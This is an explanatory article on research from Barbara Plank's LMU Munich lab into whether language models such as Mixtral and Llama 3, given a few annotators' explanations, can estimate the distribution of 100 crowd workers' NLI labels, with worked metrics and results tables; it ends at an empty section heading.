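# Barbara Plank's group on whether language models can approximate human judgment distributions

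## What a human judgment distribution is and why Plank's group tried to estimate one

Most language technology learns from text that people have labelled by hand. Researchers usually collect a few labels for each text, keep the one that most annotators chose and discard the rest. This loses very little for some texts, but competent readers disagree about others. Asking a hundred people to label the same text and counting their answers gives a human judgment distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label for that text. Collecting a hundred labels per text is slow and expensive, so researchers at LMU Munich have tested whether a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can estimate the distribution from a few people's labels and written reasons.

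Barbara Plank, the senior author of that work, holds the chair for AI and Computational Linguistics at LMU Munich and directs its MaiNLP research lab. She is also the 2026 president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

### The task and one contested item

The group's test case is natural language inference (NLI), in which an annotator reads a short text and decides whether a statement is true given the text (entailment), undetermined (neutral) or false (contradiction). *Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the central paper in this work, examines one item closely. Its text announces that Krugman's column will now be called The Dismal Science, a phrase the essayist Thomas Carlyle coined. The statement is "Krugman writes novels."

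Four expert explanations accompany the item. Two support contradiction. One is "Krugman is a columnist, he doesn't write novels", and the other is that the text concerns a column, which appears in a newspaper. The remaining two support neutral. One is that Krugman writes a column, but it is unclear whether he also writes novels. The other, which is odder, is that the column might itself be a "novel column", or else something like an essay column.

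The text does not rule out that Krugman writes novels as well as a column, which supports the label neutral. A reader who assumes that the column is Krugman's job will lean towards contradiction. The definitions of the three labels do not specify how much a reader may infer from what a text leaves out, so a majority vote would choose a label without resolving the disagreement.

### Variation as distinct from error

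Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed "human label variation" as a common name for differences between annotators' labels that have valid reasons: the item is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain, people hold different views, or more than one answer is right. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The term excludes mistakes, such as those caused by a lapse in attention, because they carry no information about the text.

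The 2022 paper is a position paper that surveys the literature and reports no new experiment. Plank accepts that a single correct label makes sense for whether a picture contains a bird, but argues that it often doesn't for whether a comment is toxic or what an indirect answer means. The paper discusses the consequences for data, modelling and evaluation. Taking a majority vote removes the disagreement from the data before anyone can study it, so Plank urges dataset makers to release every annotator's labels, even if only for a small subset, with information about the annotators and the process. In modelling, the older practice is to merge the labels into one or drop the contested items. Dropping them wastes data, and Plank cites a study in which training only on high-agreement items gave worse performance. One alternative is to train on soft labels, which are probability distributions over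 the possible labels. In evaluation, a model that puts 51% on the right label gets the same accuracy score as one that puts 99% there. Plank found that most papers with new methods for learning from variation still scored their models against single labels.

The claim that variation is common was well supported. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, whom Plank cites, had asked 50 crowd workers to judge nearly 500 NLI items in 2019 and found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. The claim that models learn better from this variation was less certain. Plank acknowledged that training directly on unmerged labels had so far shown more promise for images than for language, where evidence was scarce, and only hypothesized that richer labels might let models learn from fewer items. Plank also described telling a mistake from a valid minority reading as an open challenge.

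### Three datasets, each built on the last

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced MNLI, a corpus of about 433,000 items, most of which have one label. Only the development and test items have five labels, because four more workers labeled each of them. The majority label among the five became the official or "gold" label.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, took development items on which only three of the five annotators had chosen the gold label and collected 100 new labels for each. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,599 MNLI items. The annotators were crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who picked one label per item and gave no reason. Because the researchers wanted to preserve genuine disagreement, they could not judge workers by how often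 they agreed with each other. Instead, they tested workers on items where more than 95% of an earlier group of 50 had chosen the same label. New workers had to get five of these right, and about 40% failed. After a training phase, roughly one item in ten was a further check, and workers whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% lost access.

The new labels showed that five votes are often too few to establish the majority view. On 32% of the MNLI items, the majority label among 100 people differed from the old gold label. One item from SNLI, an older corpus also used in ChaosNLI, pairs a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Other items have no majority. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*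 (Choi, 2026) lists one that pairs a comment that tourist offices can be very helpful with the statement that some are very unhelpful. It received 25 votes for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction.

ChaosNLI was designed to contain far more contested items than NLI data in general. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected new labels for 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. They measured the entropy of these labels, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and rises as answers spread out. It averaged 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. Choi therefore restricts every claim drawn from the dataset to low-agreement items, and the Munich results need the same restriction.

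The reasons come from a smaller collection, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which also has Plank as senior author. It uses 500 MNLI items drawn at random from ChaosNLI. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. Chen and colleagues describe them as expert linguists. Each annotator could choose more than one label for an item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each one, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

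A month or more later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, including their own, without seeing who had written which. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their explanation. For example, one text puts the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had chosen entailment, and on second reading all four rejected the explanation. Another had chosen contradiction and later rejected their own explanation. Two of the other three found it sensible, but the label still counted as an error because, under this strict rule, only the judgments of those who had chosen a label mattered. Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 were errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item, so much of the variation survived the second reading.

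### Many labels or a few reasons

By a rough calculation, explained labels from four people take less time to collect than bare labels from a hundred, but they require trained annotators, who are harder to recruit in large numbers. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten items, so 100 labels cost up to about $5 per item. At a mean of 21 seconds per label, including breaks, those labels take about 35 minutes of work. The four VariErr annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round, or about 12 minutes per item for all four together.

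Four people are also too few to estimate a distribution accurately. If a share *p* of all annotators would choose neutral, the share in a random sample of *n* has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For an evenly split item, the standard error is 25 percentage points with four annotators and 5 with a hundred. The Krugman explanations split two to two, but four people drawn at random from a population that favours contradiction by 70 to 30 would also split evenly about a quarter of the time.

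The four do give reasons for their choice. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a later paper from Plank's lab, show how much of this reasoning a count of labels misses. They had the same five people judge a statement first against a picture's caption and then against the picture itself. Among the items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted, they compared 850 pairs of explanations, and in 157 the annotator had kept the label but changed the reason. They collected each explanation together with its label and from the same person, as was done for VariErr, because a reason that somebody else supplies afterwards may not be the one that led to the choice.

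### Asking the model directly

It would be cheaper to take the distribution directly from a model, without human annotators. Lee, An and Thorne (2023) tried two ways of doing this on NLI in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* In the first, they gave a model the same question many times and counted its answers, as if each run were another annotator. In the second, they gave it the question once and read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, which they compare to asking one person to score every option. They tested nine language models, from 780 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and used the method that suited each model best.

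Their results for the MNLI part of ChaosNLI can be read as the share of votes that would have to change to turn a model's distribution into the human one, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. For the better of the two GPT-3 versions, this was 0.40, or 40 votes in every hundred. Flan-T5-XXL, which is one sixteenth the size but had seen NLI data in training, was closer to the human distribution at 0.29. Stable Vicuna was also closer, at 0.34, even though it matched the majority label on only 45% of items, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

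Overconfidence explains much of the gap between the models' label distributions and people's. On most items GPT-3 put nearly all its probability on one label, with an entropy below 0.1, while the entropy of the human labels was mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. The gap widened on the 100 items that divided people most, where GPT-3's distance from the human distribution was 0.49 and Stable Vicuna came closest at 0.24. Lee and colleagues attributed Stable Vicuna's result to coincidence, since it was uncertain about nearly everything. A model that always spreads its probability evenly will score well on items where people are evenly split, whatever the items are about.

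Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, asked GPT-3.5 for the distribution directly. Their prompt told the model to act as an expert annotator who considers multiple worldviews and to give a probability for each of two labels. The task was more subjective than NLI. It used three English datasets and one Arabic dataset on whether a text is offensive, hateful, abusive or sexist. GPT-3.5 gave one label 0.8 and the other 0.2 especially often. It rarely gave all the weight to one label, even though the annotators had agreed completely on between 42% and 86% of the items, depending on the dataset. When the label it gave the higher probability was wrong, it had called a harmless text harmful at least 91% of the time on every dataset.

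GPT-3.5 beat a simple baseline on two of the four datasets and did worse on the other two, as measured by cross-entropy, which falls as the predicted distribution approaches the human one. With English prompts, it scored between 3.7 and 5.8, while the best systems trained for these tasks scored between 0.19 and 0.47. The comparison is coarse because only three to eight people labelled each text. Three annotators, as in the Arabic dataset, cannot produce a split of 0.2 to 0.8.

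GPT-3's answers were overconfident and GPT-3.5's were routinely hedged, and neither model's spread of answers followed the spread of human opinion from item to item. Both models are several generations old, so these results can't be used to predict how a 2026 model would respond to the same prompts. Neither study gave the model people's reasons for their judgments. Chen and colleagues point out that NLI datasets with explanations were not yet available when Lee and colleagues published.

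VariErr changed that, and because its items come from ChaosNLI, each already had answers from 100 people for comparison. Chen, a doctoral student in Plank's lab, and colleagues took the 341 VariErr items that have exactly four explanations. They showed the explanations to a model and converted its scores for the three answer options into probabilities, called a model judgment distribution. They wanted to know whether a few explanations would bring that distribution closer to the one from 100 people and, if so, whether the results could serve as soft labels for training smaller models, in place of labels from a hundred crowd workers.

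## How the method gets a label distribution out of a language model

A language model's reply to an NLI item normally names a single label. To get three probabilities instead, Chen and colleagues turn the item into a multiple-choice question and use the scores the model gives to the letters A, B and C as it begins its reply. They had found in early trials that asking directly for a distribution did not work well. They used Mixtral-8x7B, from Mistral AI, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, from Meta. Anyone can download and run either model, and so inspect its scores.

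### Posing the item as a question

The basic prompt gives the text and the statement, lists the three labels as options A, B and C, and tells the model to select one and start its answer with a single letter. Another version adds the annotators' explanations, without their labels, as numbered comments between the statement and the options, and tells the model to base its selection on them. The last version uses explicit explanations, which end with the annotator's label, as in "so I choose Contradiction".

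Chen and colleagues added the labels because the models sometimes misread the comments. Annotators often justify a neutral label with phrases such as "do not mention", which the models sometimes took as support for contradiction. Mixtral made the same mistake on the Krugman item even without comments. It wrote that the text "does not give any information about Krugman writing novels" and concluded that the statement was a contradiction.

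Explicit explanations state the label, so the model gets four human labels as well as four reasons. This makes the results harder to interpret, because none of the three prompts gives the labels without the reasons, and a gain from explicit explanations could come largely from the labels.

### Converting scores into probabilities

Before a model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Chen and colleagues take the scores for the first token of the reply, keep those for A, B and C, and discard the rest. They then convert the three scores into probabilities in two ways. Simple normalisation divides each score by the sum of the three:

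*p*(A) = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B) + *s*(C)]

The softmax function divides each score by a number τ, called the temperature, and takes the exponential before dividing by the sum:

*p*(A) = exp(*s*(A)/τ) / [exp(*s*(A)/τ) + exp(*s*(B)/τ) + exp(*s*(C)/τ)]

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly, and a low one concentrates it on the highest score. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives the model's own relative probabilities of starting its reply with each of the three letters. Chen and colleagues use 20, which flattens these probabilities greatly. They chose a high temperature because they thought a low one would erase the variation they were looking for, and because they wanted results comparable with those from simple normalisation. In small trials, the match with human labels improved as the temperature rose from zero and then worsened, but they did not search for the best value.

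### Averaging over letters and comments

Language models tend to favour certain letters in multiple-choice questions, often A, regardless of the options' content. Chen and colleagues therefore ask each question six times, once for every way of assigning the three labels to the three letters, and average the results for each label. Each label is option A in two of the six prompts, so a constant preference for A affects all three labels equally.

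The order of the explanations also affects the scores. In "serial" mode, the prompt contains all the explanations at once, and the researchers run it in every possible order. Four explanations have 24 orders, and each order is run with all six letter assignments, which makes 144 prompts per item. In "parallel" mode, each prompt contains one explanation, so an item needs 4 × 6 = 24 prompts. The 341 items therefore need 49,104 prompts in serial mode and 8,184 in parallel mode.

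Serial mode, which Chen and colleagues considered the more intuitive design, lets the model compare one reason with another. In parallel mode, no prompt contains two competing reasons, so disagreement appears only when the researchers average the outputs. With explicit explanations, a model that repeated the label in each prompt would reproduce the distribution of the four annotators' votes, softened by the temperature.

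### The Krugman item worked through

Chen and colleagues published Mixtral's scores for the Krugman item with the comments in two orders. For this case study they used what they call "assistant" mode, which places the human comments where the model's earlier reply would normally go. They expected this to make the model give the comments more weight. The mode helped with Mixtral but not with Llama 3, and they had no firm explanation for the difference. The comments did not include labels, and each row below comes from a single prompt, without averaging.

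With no comments, the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction were 5.9, 6.3 and 43.3. Simple normalisation divides each score by their sum, which gives 0.78 for contradiction.

| Comments in the prompt, in order | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| One for contradiction | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Both for contradiction | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
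| Both for contradiction, one for neutral | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Both for contradiction, both for neutral | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| One for neutral | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Both for neutral | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Both for neutral, one for contradiction | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Both for neutral, both for contradiction | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

With all four comments, neutral ranked first in both orders, but its lead over contradiction was 16 points in one and 4 in the other. Comments near the end usually had more influence, so serial mode averages over all the orders.

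Adding a comment sometimes lowered the probability of the label it supported. The comment that Krugman is a columnist and doesn't write novels supports contradiction, yet adding it to the bare question lowered the probability of contradiction from 0.78 to 0.61 and nearly tripled that of neutral. In the reverse order, where this comment came last, adding it again lowered contradiction, from 0.46 to 0.41. One item can't establish a pattern, but these shifts would be surprising if the model simply counted the reasons on each side.

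### How the conversion sets the spread

Softmax gives contradiction a probability of 0.76 at a temperature of 20, 0.95 at 10 and 0.999 at 5, all from the same three starting scores. At a temperature of 1, the other two labels together would get less than one part in a quadrillion. How much disagreement appears in the model's output therefore depends heavily on the temperature the researcher picks.

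Chen and colleagues included simple normalisation because it has no such setting, but its result changes when the same amount is added to every score. A model's choice of token depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to each would leave its behaviour unchanged while lowering the normalised share for contradiction from 0.78 to 0.40. The formula also fails when some scores are negative. *A Rose by Any Other Name*, a 2024 follow-up by Chen, Peng and colleagues, therefore keeps it only for Llama 3, whose scores were all positive, and uses softmax for Mixtral (temperature 20) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (temperature 10).

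Temperature is usually fitted on a separate set of labelled examples, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) describes. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) gave 18 models multiple-choice test questions and read the first-token scores in much the same way. The larger models put almost all their probability on one option, so the researchers fitted each model's temperature directly to the test takers' answers. They fitted and evaluated on the same questions, so their results are a best case. Even so, the models were poor at predicting which wrong answers would attract people. Adjusting the temperature changes how far apart the options are without changing their ranking within a prompt.

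Fitting the temperature to human answers also requires some human distributions, which the Munich method is meant to avoid collecting. Without them, it is unclear what a flat distribution means. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes between people giving several different answers and the model's prediction being unreliable. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution in both cases.

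### Whether the first letter matches the written answer

The method also assumes that a model's reply begins with its answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), another study from Plank's lab, had cast doubt on this. The researchers tested six models on 414 survey questions about public issues and on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. For each question, they compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the full written reply, using a separately trained model to identify that option. The rates below are for MMLU, with the models instructed to give only a single letter.

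| Model | First letter and written answer differ | Accuracy by written answer | Accuracy by first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

On the survey questions, the mismatch for the smallest Llama 2 model reached 66.2%. Mismatches arose partly because models refused to answer or began with a word such as "Sure". The first token can also match an option letter without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. The prompt format also mattered. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with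 the answer C, the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32% under their strictest instruction.

The strictest instruction was "start your answer with a single letter", which Chen and colleagues also use. On the survey questions, it produced fewer mismatches than the loosest instruction for five of the six models. Mixtral also had the lowest mismatch rate on MMLU, and in all nine Krugman prompts its written answer began with the highest-scoring letter. The objection is therefore fairly weak for Mixtral. Llama 3 was not tested, and the 13.2% for Llama 2 70B is only a rough guide to the newer model.

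Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the written answer instead of relying on the first token alone. A second study from the lab, *Look at the Text* (2024), supports this for models with high mismatch rates. Wang, Hu and colleagues introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options, then measured how much the answers varied. For Gemma 7B, a Google model with a 56.8% mismatch, the entropy under reordering was 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for written ones. For Mistral 7B v0.2, with a 10.2% mismatch, it was 0.52 for both. Each written answer gives only one label, so getting a distribution this way would require sampling many replies and counting them, as Lee and colleagues had done.

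Both studies compare only the top choice. A distribution also depends on the scores of the letters the model did not choose, which can be very low. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a model judging evidence had to answer with one of four letters. The three it did not choose had log probabilities between −24 and −30, which correspond to probabilities below one in ten billion, and punctuation marks ranked above them. In a second test, the model wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, and the researchers examined the scores for the token that began the verdict. The written reasoning had already determined the verdict by then, so the token scores no longer showed which other answers the model might have given.

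Low scores may still carry useful information. Wang, Zhang and Choi, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used models to rate the quality of texts and found that averaging over the whole distribution of possible ratings worked better than taking the most likely one. For simulated surveys, however, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) advise against methods based on token probabilities. In *Survey Response Generation*, which Plank co-wrote, they compared eight ways of getting answers from ten models, including three sizes of Llama 3, and got better group-level distributions when the models wrote out percentages.

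Much of the trouble was that answers changed with the prompt format. Ahnert and colleagues presented the same options as letters or in full, and in normal or reverse order. The larger models' first-token answers scored 0.27 for agreement across these formats, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.74 when the models had to write out one valid option. Chen and colleagues average over six letter assignments, which addresses some of this instability. Their task is also different, because an NLI prompt supplies the text and the annotators' reasons, while the survey prompts asked models to predict a person's political views from a short description.

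## How close the model's distributions came to the human ones

Chen and colleagues compared the distributions from Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3 70B with the votes of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators on each of the 341 items. They used three measures of distance and averaged the results over the items.

### Three measures of distance

Total variation distance (TVD) is the measure behind the GPT-3 results above, the share of votes that would have to change. With *P*(*x*) for the human share of label *x* and *Q*(*x*) for the model's probability, the formula is:

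TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

Total variation distance (TVD) runs from 0 to 1. The study's target was the crowd's votes, but this example uses the four experts' even split on the Krugman item, which gives human shares of 0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0.5 for contradiction. Without explanations, Mixtral's probabilities were 0.107, 0.113 and 0.780. These differ from the human shares by 0.107, 0.387 and 0.280, and half the sum gives a TVD of 0.39. With all four explanations in the prompt, the two for contradiction first, the probabilities were 0.155, 0.503 and 0.342, which lowers the TVD to 0.16.

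Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two probabilities as a ratio and weights each label by its human share:

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

KL has no upper limit, because the ratio grows without bound as *Q* approaches zero. A model therefore scores very badly if it gives almost no probability to a label that some people chose. Swapping *P* and *Q* also changes the result, and Chen and colleagues always put the human distribution first. On the Krugman item, explanations lower the KL from 0.52 to 0.19.

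Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) compares each distribution with their midpoint, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

JSD = √[½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)]

It is symmetric and always finite, since the midpoint is zero only where both distributions are zero. The value for the Krugman item falls from 0.34 to 0.25.

### The distances and their baselines

The model rows below use simple normalisation. "Reasons" means explanations without labels, and "reasons and labels" means explicit explanations.

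| Compared with ChaosNLI | KL | JSD | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single MNLI labels | 9.288 | 0.422 | 0.435 |
| Five MNLI labels | 1.242 | 0.281 | 0.295 |
| VariErr labels | 3.604 | 0.282 | 0.296 |
| Uniform guess | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.350 |
| Mixtral, no explanations | 0.433 | 0.291 | 0.340 |
| Mixtral, reasons, parallel | 0.339 | 0.258 | 0.295 |
| Mixtral, reasons and labels, parallel | 0.245 | 0.211 | 0.239 |
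| Llama 3, no explanations | 0.259 | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3, reasons, serial | 0.255 | 0.259 | 0.281 |
| Llama 3, reasons and labels, serial | 0.235 | 0.247 | 0.266 |

Explicit explanations brought both models' distributions closer to the human ones. Mixtral's total variation distance (TVD) fell from 0.340 to 0.239 in parallel mode, and Llama 3's fell from 0.284 to 0.266 in serial mode. With softmax, the best TVDs were slightly lower, at 0.232 for Mixtral and 0.245 for Llama 3.

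Much of this gain came from the labels. For Mixtral, the reasons alone lowered the TVD by 0.045, and adding the labels lowered it by a further 0.056. For Llama 3, the reasons alone changed the TVD by only 0.003, and the labels accounted for nearly all of the small improvement.

A uniform guess, which gives each label a probability of one third, had a TVD of 0.350, only slightly worse than Mixtral without explanations. Its KL was better than Mixtral's, at 0.364 against 0.433. The uniform guess does well because ChaosNLI consists of contested items. Its KL equals log 3 minus the entropy of the human votes, so it shrinks as people disagree more.

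For a lower bound, Nie and colleagues had collected votes from a second group of 100 people on 200 of the MNLI items. The two groups differed by 0.070 in JSD and 0.038 in KL. Mixtral's best JSD, 0.208 with softmax, was about three times the difference between the human groups. Size alone has not closed the gap. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which included a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, also found that every model was closer to the human distributions than chance but much further from them than people are from each other.

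An average can also obscure which items have the largest errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models each voted on ChaosNLI items. The panel's mean TVD from the human distribution was 0.192 on the third of items with the least human disagreement and 0.345 on the third with the most, where a majority label loses the most information.

### Why small samples do badly on KL

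Both models scored much better than the VariErr labels on KL, but this shows little. Suppose that 5 of 100 crowd workers choose entailment on an item where none of the four experts did. That label contributes 0.05 × log(0.05/0), which is infinite. A finite score requires replacing each zero with a small number, and the size of that number largely determines the result. The published scores are consistent with a replacement of one ten-billionth. Using one hundred-thousandth instead would have lowered the KL of the single MNLI labels from 9.3 to about 4.3. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so the models avoid this penalty however poor their estimates are.

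TVD and JSD give a fairer comparison. The VariErr labels had a TVD of 0.296 from the crowd's distribution, and both models came closer when given those labels and the reasons. Even this comparison favours the models, because four votes are coarse. If a crowd splits 60, 35 and 5, the votes of four people drawn at random from it will differ from that split by a TVD of about 0.25 on average. Smoothing the four votes by mixing them with a uniform distribution might reduce this error. Chen and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so it is unclear how much Mixtral adds beyond smoothing the labels in its prompt.

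### Training smaller models on the results

Second, Chen and colleagues tested whether the models' distributions work as soft labels. They first trained BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller language models from 2018 and 2019, on MNLI's single labels to teach them the task. They then trained both models further on the 341 items, using a different set of labels each time. They split the other 1,258 MNLI items in ChaosNLI equally into a development set, for choosing the best version of each classifier, and a test set.

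The main score was weighted F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it predicts that label with the share of the label's true cases it finds. The weighted score averages these results, giving common labels more weight. The majority vote of the 100 annotators counted as the correct label, so F1 measures only the top choice. In the table below, the model rows use simple normalisation and parallel mode, and the F1 scores are from the test set.

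| Training labels | TVD | Distance correlation | BERT F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, 100 people | 0 | 1 | 0.646 | 0.650 |
| Five MNLI labels | 0.295 | 0.795 | 0.543 | 0.604 |
| Single MNLI labels | 0.435 | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.603 |
| VariErr labels | 0.296 | 0.688 | 0.559 | 0.589 |
| Llama 3, no explanations | 0.284 | 0.689 | 0.526 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3, reasons | 0.283 | 0.818 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
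| Llama 3, reasons and labels | 0.273 | 0.809 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Mixtral, no explanations | 0.340 | 0.609 | 0.422 | 0.466 |
| Mixtral, reasons | 0.295 | 0.731 | 0.428 | 0.502 |
| Mixtral, reasons and labels | 0.239 | 0.719 | 0.514 | 0.565 |

Classifiers trained on ChaosNLI's own labels performed best. With explicit explanations, Llama 3's labels came next for RoBERTa and roughly tied with single MNLI labels for BERT. Mixtral's labels did clearly worse, although they were closer to the human distributions in TVD. The test set had only 629 items, so a gap of one or two points could be chance, but Mixtral trailed Llama 3 by seven points with BERT and more than five with RoBERTa.

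The classifiers ranked differently on how well they predicted the spread of votes. Chen and colleagues report both KL and cross-entropy for this test. Cross-entropy equals KL plus the entropy of the human votes, so the two should differ by the same amount for every classifier. They do only when the published KL scores are multiplied by three, which suggests that the software averaged over the three labels instead of summing them, as the definition requires. With that correction, BERT's KL on the test set was 0.23 after training on ChaosNLI's labels, 0.29 on Llama 3's with explicit explanations, 0.32 on Mixtral's and 2.11 on the single MNLI labels. BERT trained on single labels thus picked the majority answer fairly well but was badly overconfident.

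The paper's discussion uses one wrong figure in arguing that a low KL does not guarantee useful training labels. It compares the uniform guess, at 0.364, with single MNLI labels, at 0.665, but 0.665 is BERT's development-set score after training on those labels. The KL between the labels themselves and ChaosNLI is 9.288. The argument holds with the correct number, since a uniform guess gives a classifier no information about which items differ.

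### Ternary plots and distance correlation

To find out why Llama 3's labels trained better classifiers, Chen and colleagues drew each set of distributions as a ternary plot, a triangle with one label at each corner and one point per item. A point is at a corner if everyone agrees on the item, and in the centre if they are evenly split. The human points, from ChaosNLI, leaned slightly towards contradiction. Mixtral's were similarly spread out but leaned towards entailment. Llama 3's were bunched so near the centre that the researchers had to enlarge the plot 3.3 times to see that they leaned towards contradiction, as the human ones did.

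The group also drew a line from each item's human point to its model point, and judged from these lines that Mixtral had made the larger errors. But Mixtral's average TVD in that setting was smaller than Llama 3's, 0.239 against 0.273. The plots may have highlighted large errors on individual items, but they don't show that Mixtral was further from the human distributions overall.

Chen and colleagues wanted a number for the similarity in shape and chose distance correlation, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, had introduced as a general test of whether two sets of measurements are related. TVD, KL and JSD compare an item's human distribution with its model distribution. Distance correlation compares items with each other, and asks whether two items that lie far apart in the human data also lie far apart in the model's.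 The calculation has four steps:

1. For every pair of items *k* and *l*, take the straight-line distance between their human distributions, *a*ₖₗ, and between their model distributions, *b*ₖₗ.
2. Arrange each set of distances in a square table. From every entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. This gives *A*ₖₗ and *B*ₖₗ, which show whether a pair is further apart than is usual for those two items.
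3. Multiply the matching entries and average the products over all *n*² entries: *V*(human, model) = (1/*n*²) Σ *A*ₖₗ*B*ₖₗ. Do the same for each table with itself.
4. Divide by the square root of the product of the two self-comparisons, and take the square root of the result: √[*V*(human, model) / √(*V*(human, human) × *V*(model, model))].

The score runs from 0 to 1. With explicit explanations in parallel mode, Llama 3's score rose from 0.689 to 0.809 and Mixtral's from 0.609 to 0.719. The five MNLI labels alone scored 0.795, so they matched the crowd's pattern across items almost as well as Llama 3 did with four people's labels and explanations.

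The explanations alone barely changed Llama 3's TVD, but they raised its distance correlation from 0.689 to 0.818 in parallel mode, and BERT's F1 rose from 0.526 to 0.582. Llama 3's probabilities stayed close to a third each, so the explanations could change how they varied from item to item without bringing them much closer to the crowd's.

### What distance correlation leaves out

Distance correlation can be high even when the model's distributions differ greatly from the human ones. Székely and colleagues proved that it does not change when one set of points is shifted, uniformly scaled, rotated or reflected. Suppose a model gave every item a mixture of one tenth of the true human distribution and nine tenths of a uniform guess. All distances between items would shrink to a tenth of their size, and the distance correlation would be 1. The TVD would be nine tenths of the uniform guess's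 0.350, or 0.315, which is worse than Llama 3's without any explanations.

Swapping two labels throughout the data makes no difference either. If *e*, *n* and *c* are the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction, the distance between items *k* and *l* is

√[(*e*ₖ − *e*ₗ)² + (*n*ₖ − *n*ₗ)² + (*c*ₖ − *c*ₗ)²]

Swapping entailment and contradiction in every item only changes the order of the three terms, so a model that copied the human distributions with those two labels swapped would also score 1. A classifier trained on that model's labels would get most of the clear cases wrong.

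Distance correlation ranked Llama 3's labels above Mixtral's, as the fine-tuning test did. Chen and colleagues concluded that distance correlation can reliably predict how well labels work for training, but their scores support a weaker claim. Mixtral's labels with explicit explanations scored 0.719, above the VariErr labels (0.688) and the single MNLI labels (0.612), though both of those sets trained better classifiers than Mixtral's did. With the reasons alone, Mixtral's labels scored 0.731 but were among the worst for training.

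The comparison can cover thirteen sets of labels: the three smaller human sets and, for each of the two models, the version without explanations and the four combinations of mode and prompt. Ranking these sets by distance correlation and by test F1 gives a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Using TVD instead of distance correlation gives about 0.3. Distance correlation is therefore the better guide to test F1, but thirteen overlapping sets with only two models are weak evidence.

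Chen and colleagues suggested that Llama 3's advantage came from the pattern across items, which distance correlation measures, and from smoothness, since earlier work had found that less confident labels can help training. They noted that raising the softmax temperature, which flattens the labels, raised the distance correlation. F1 mostly moved in the opposite direction. For RoBERTa trained on Llama 3's labels from explicit explanations in serial mode, test F1 was 0.610 at a temperature of 20 and 0.622 at 5. For Mixtral without explanations, it rose from 0.472 to 0.542. The single MNLI labels, which are the least smooth, also trained fairly good classifiers. Smoothness may help a classifier match the spread of votes, but it explains differences in F1 poorly.

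### Whose distribution is the target?

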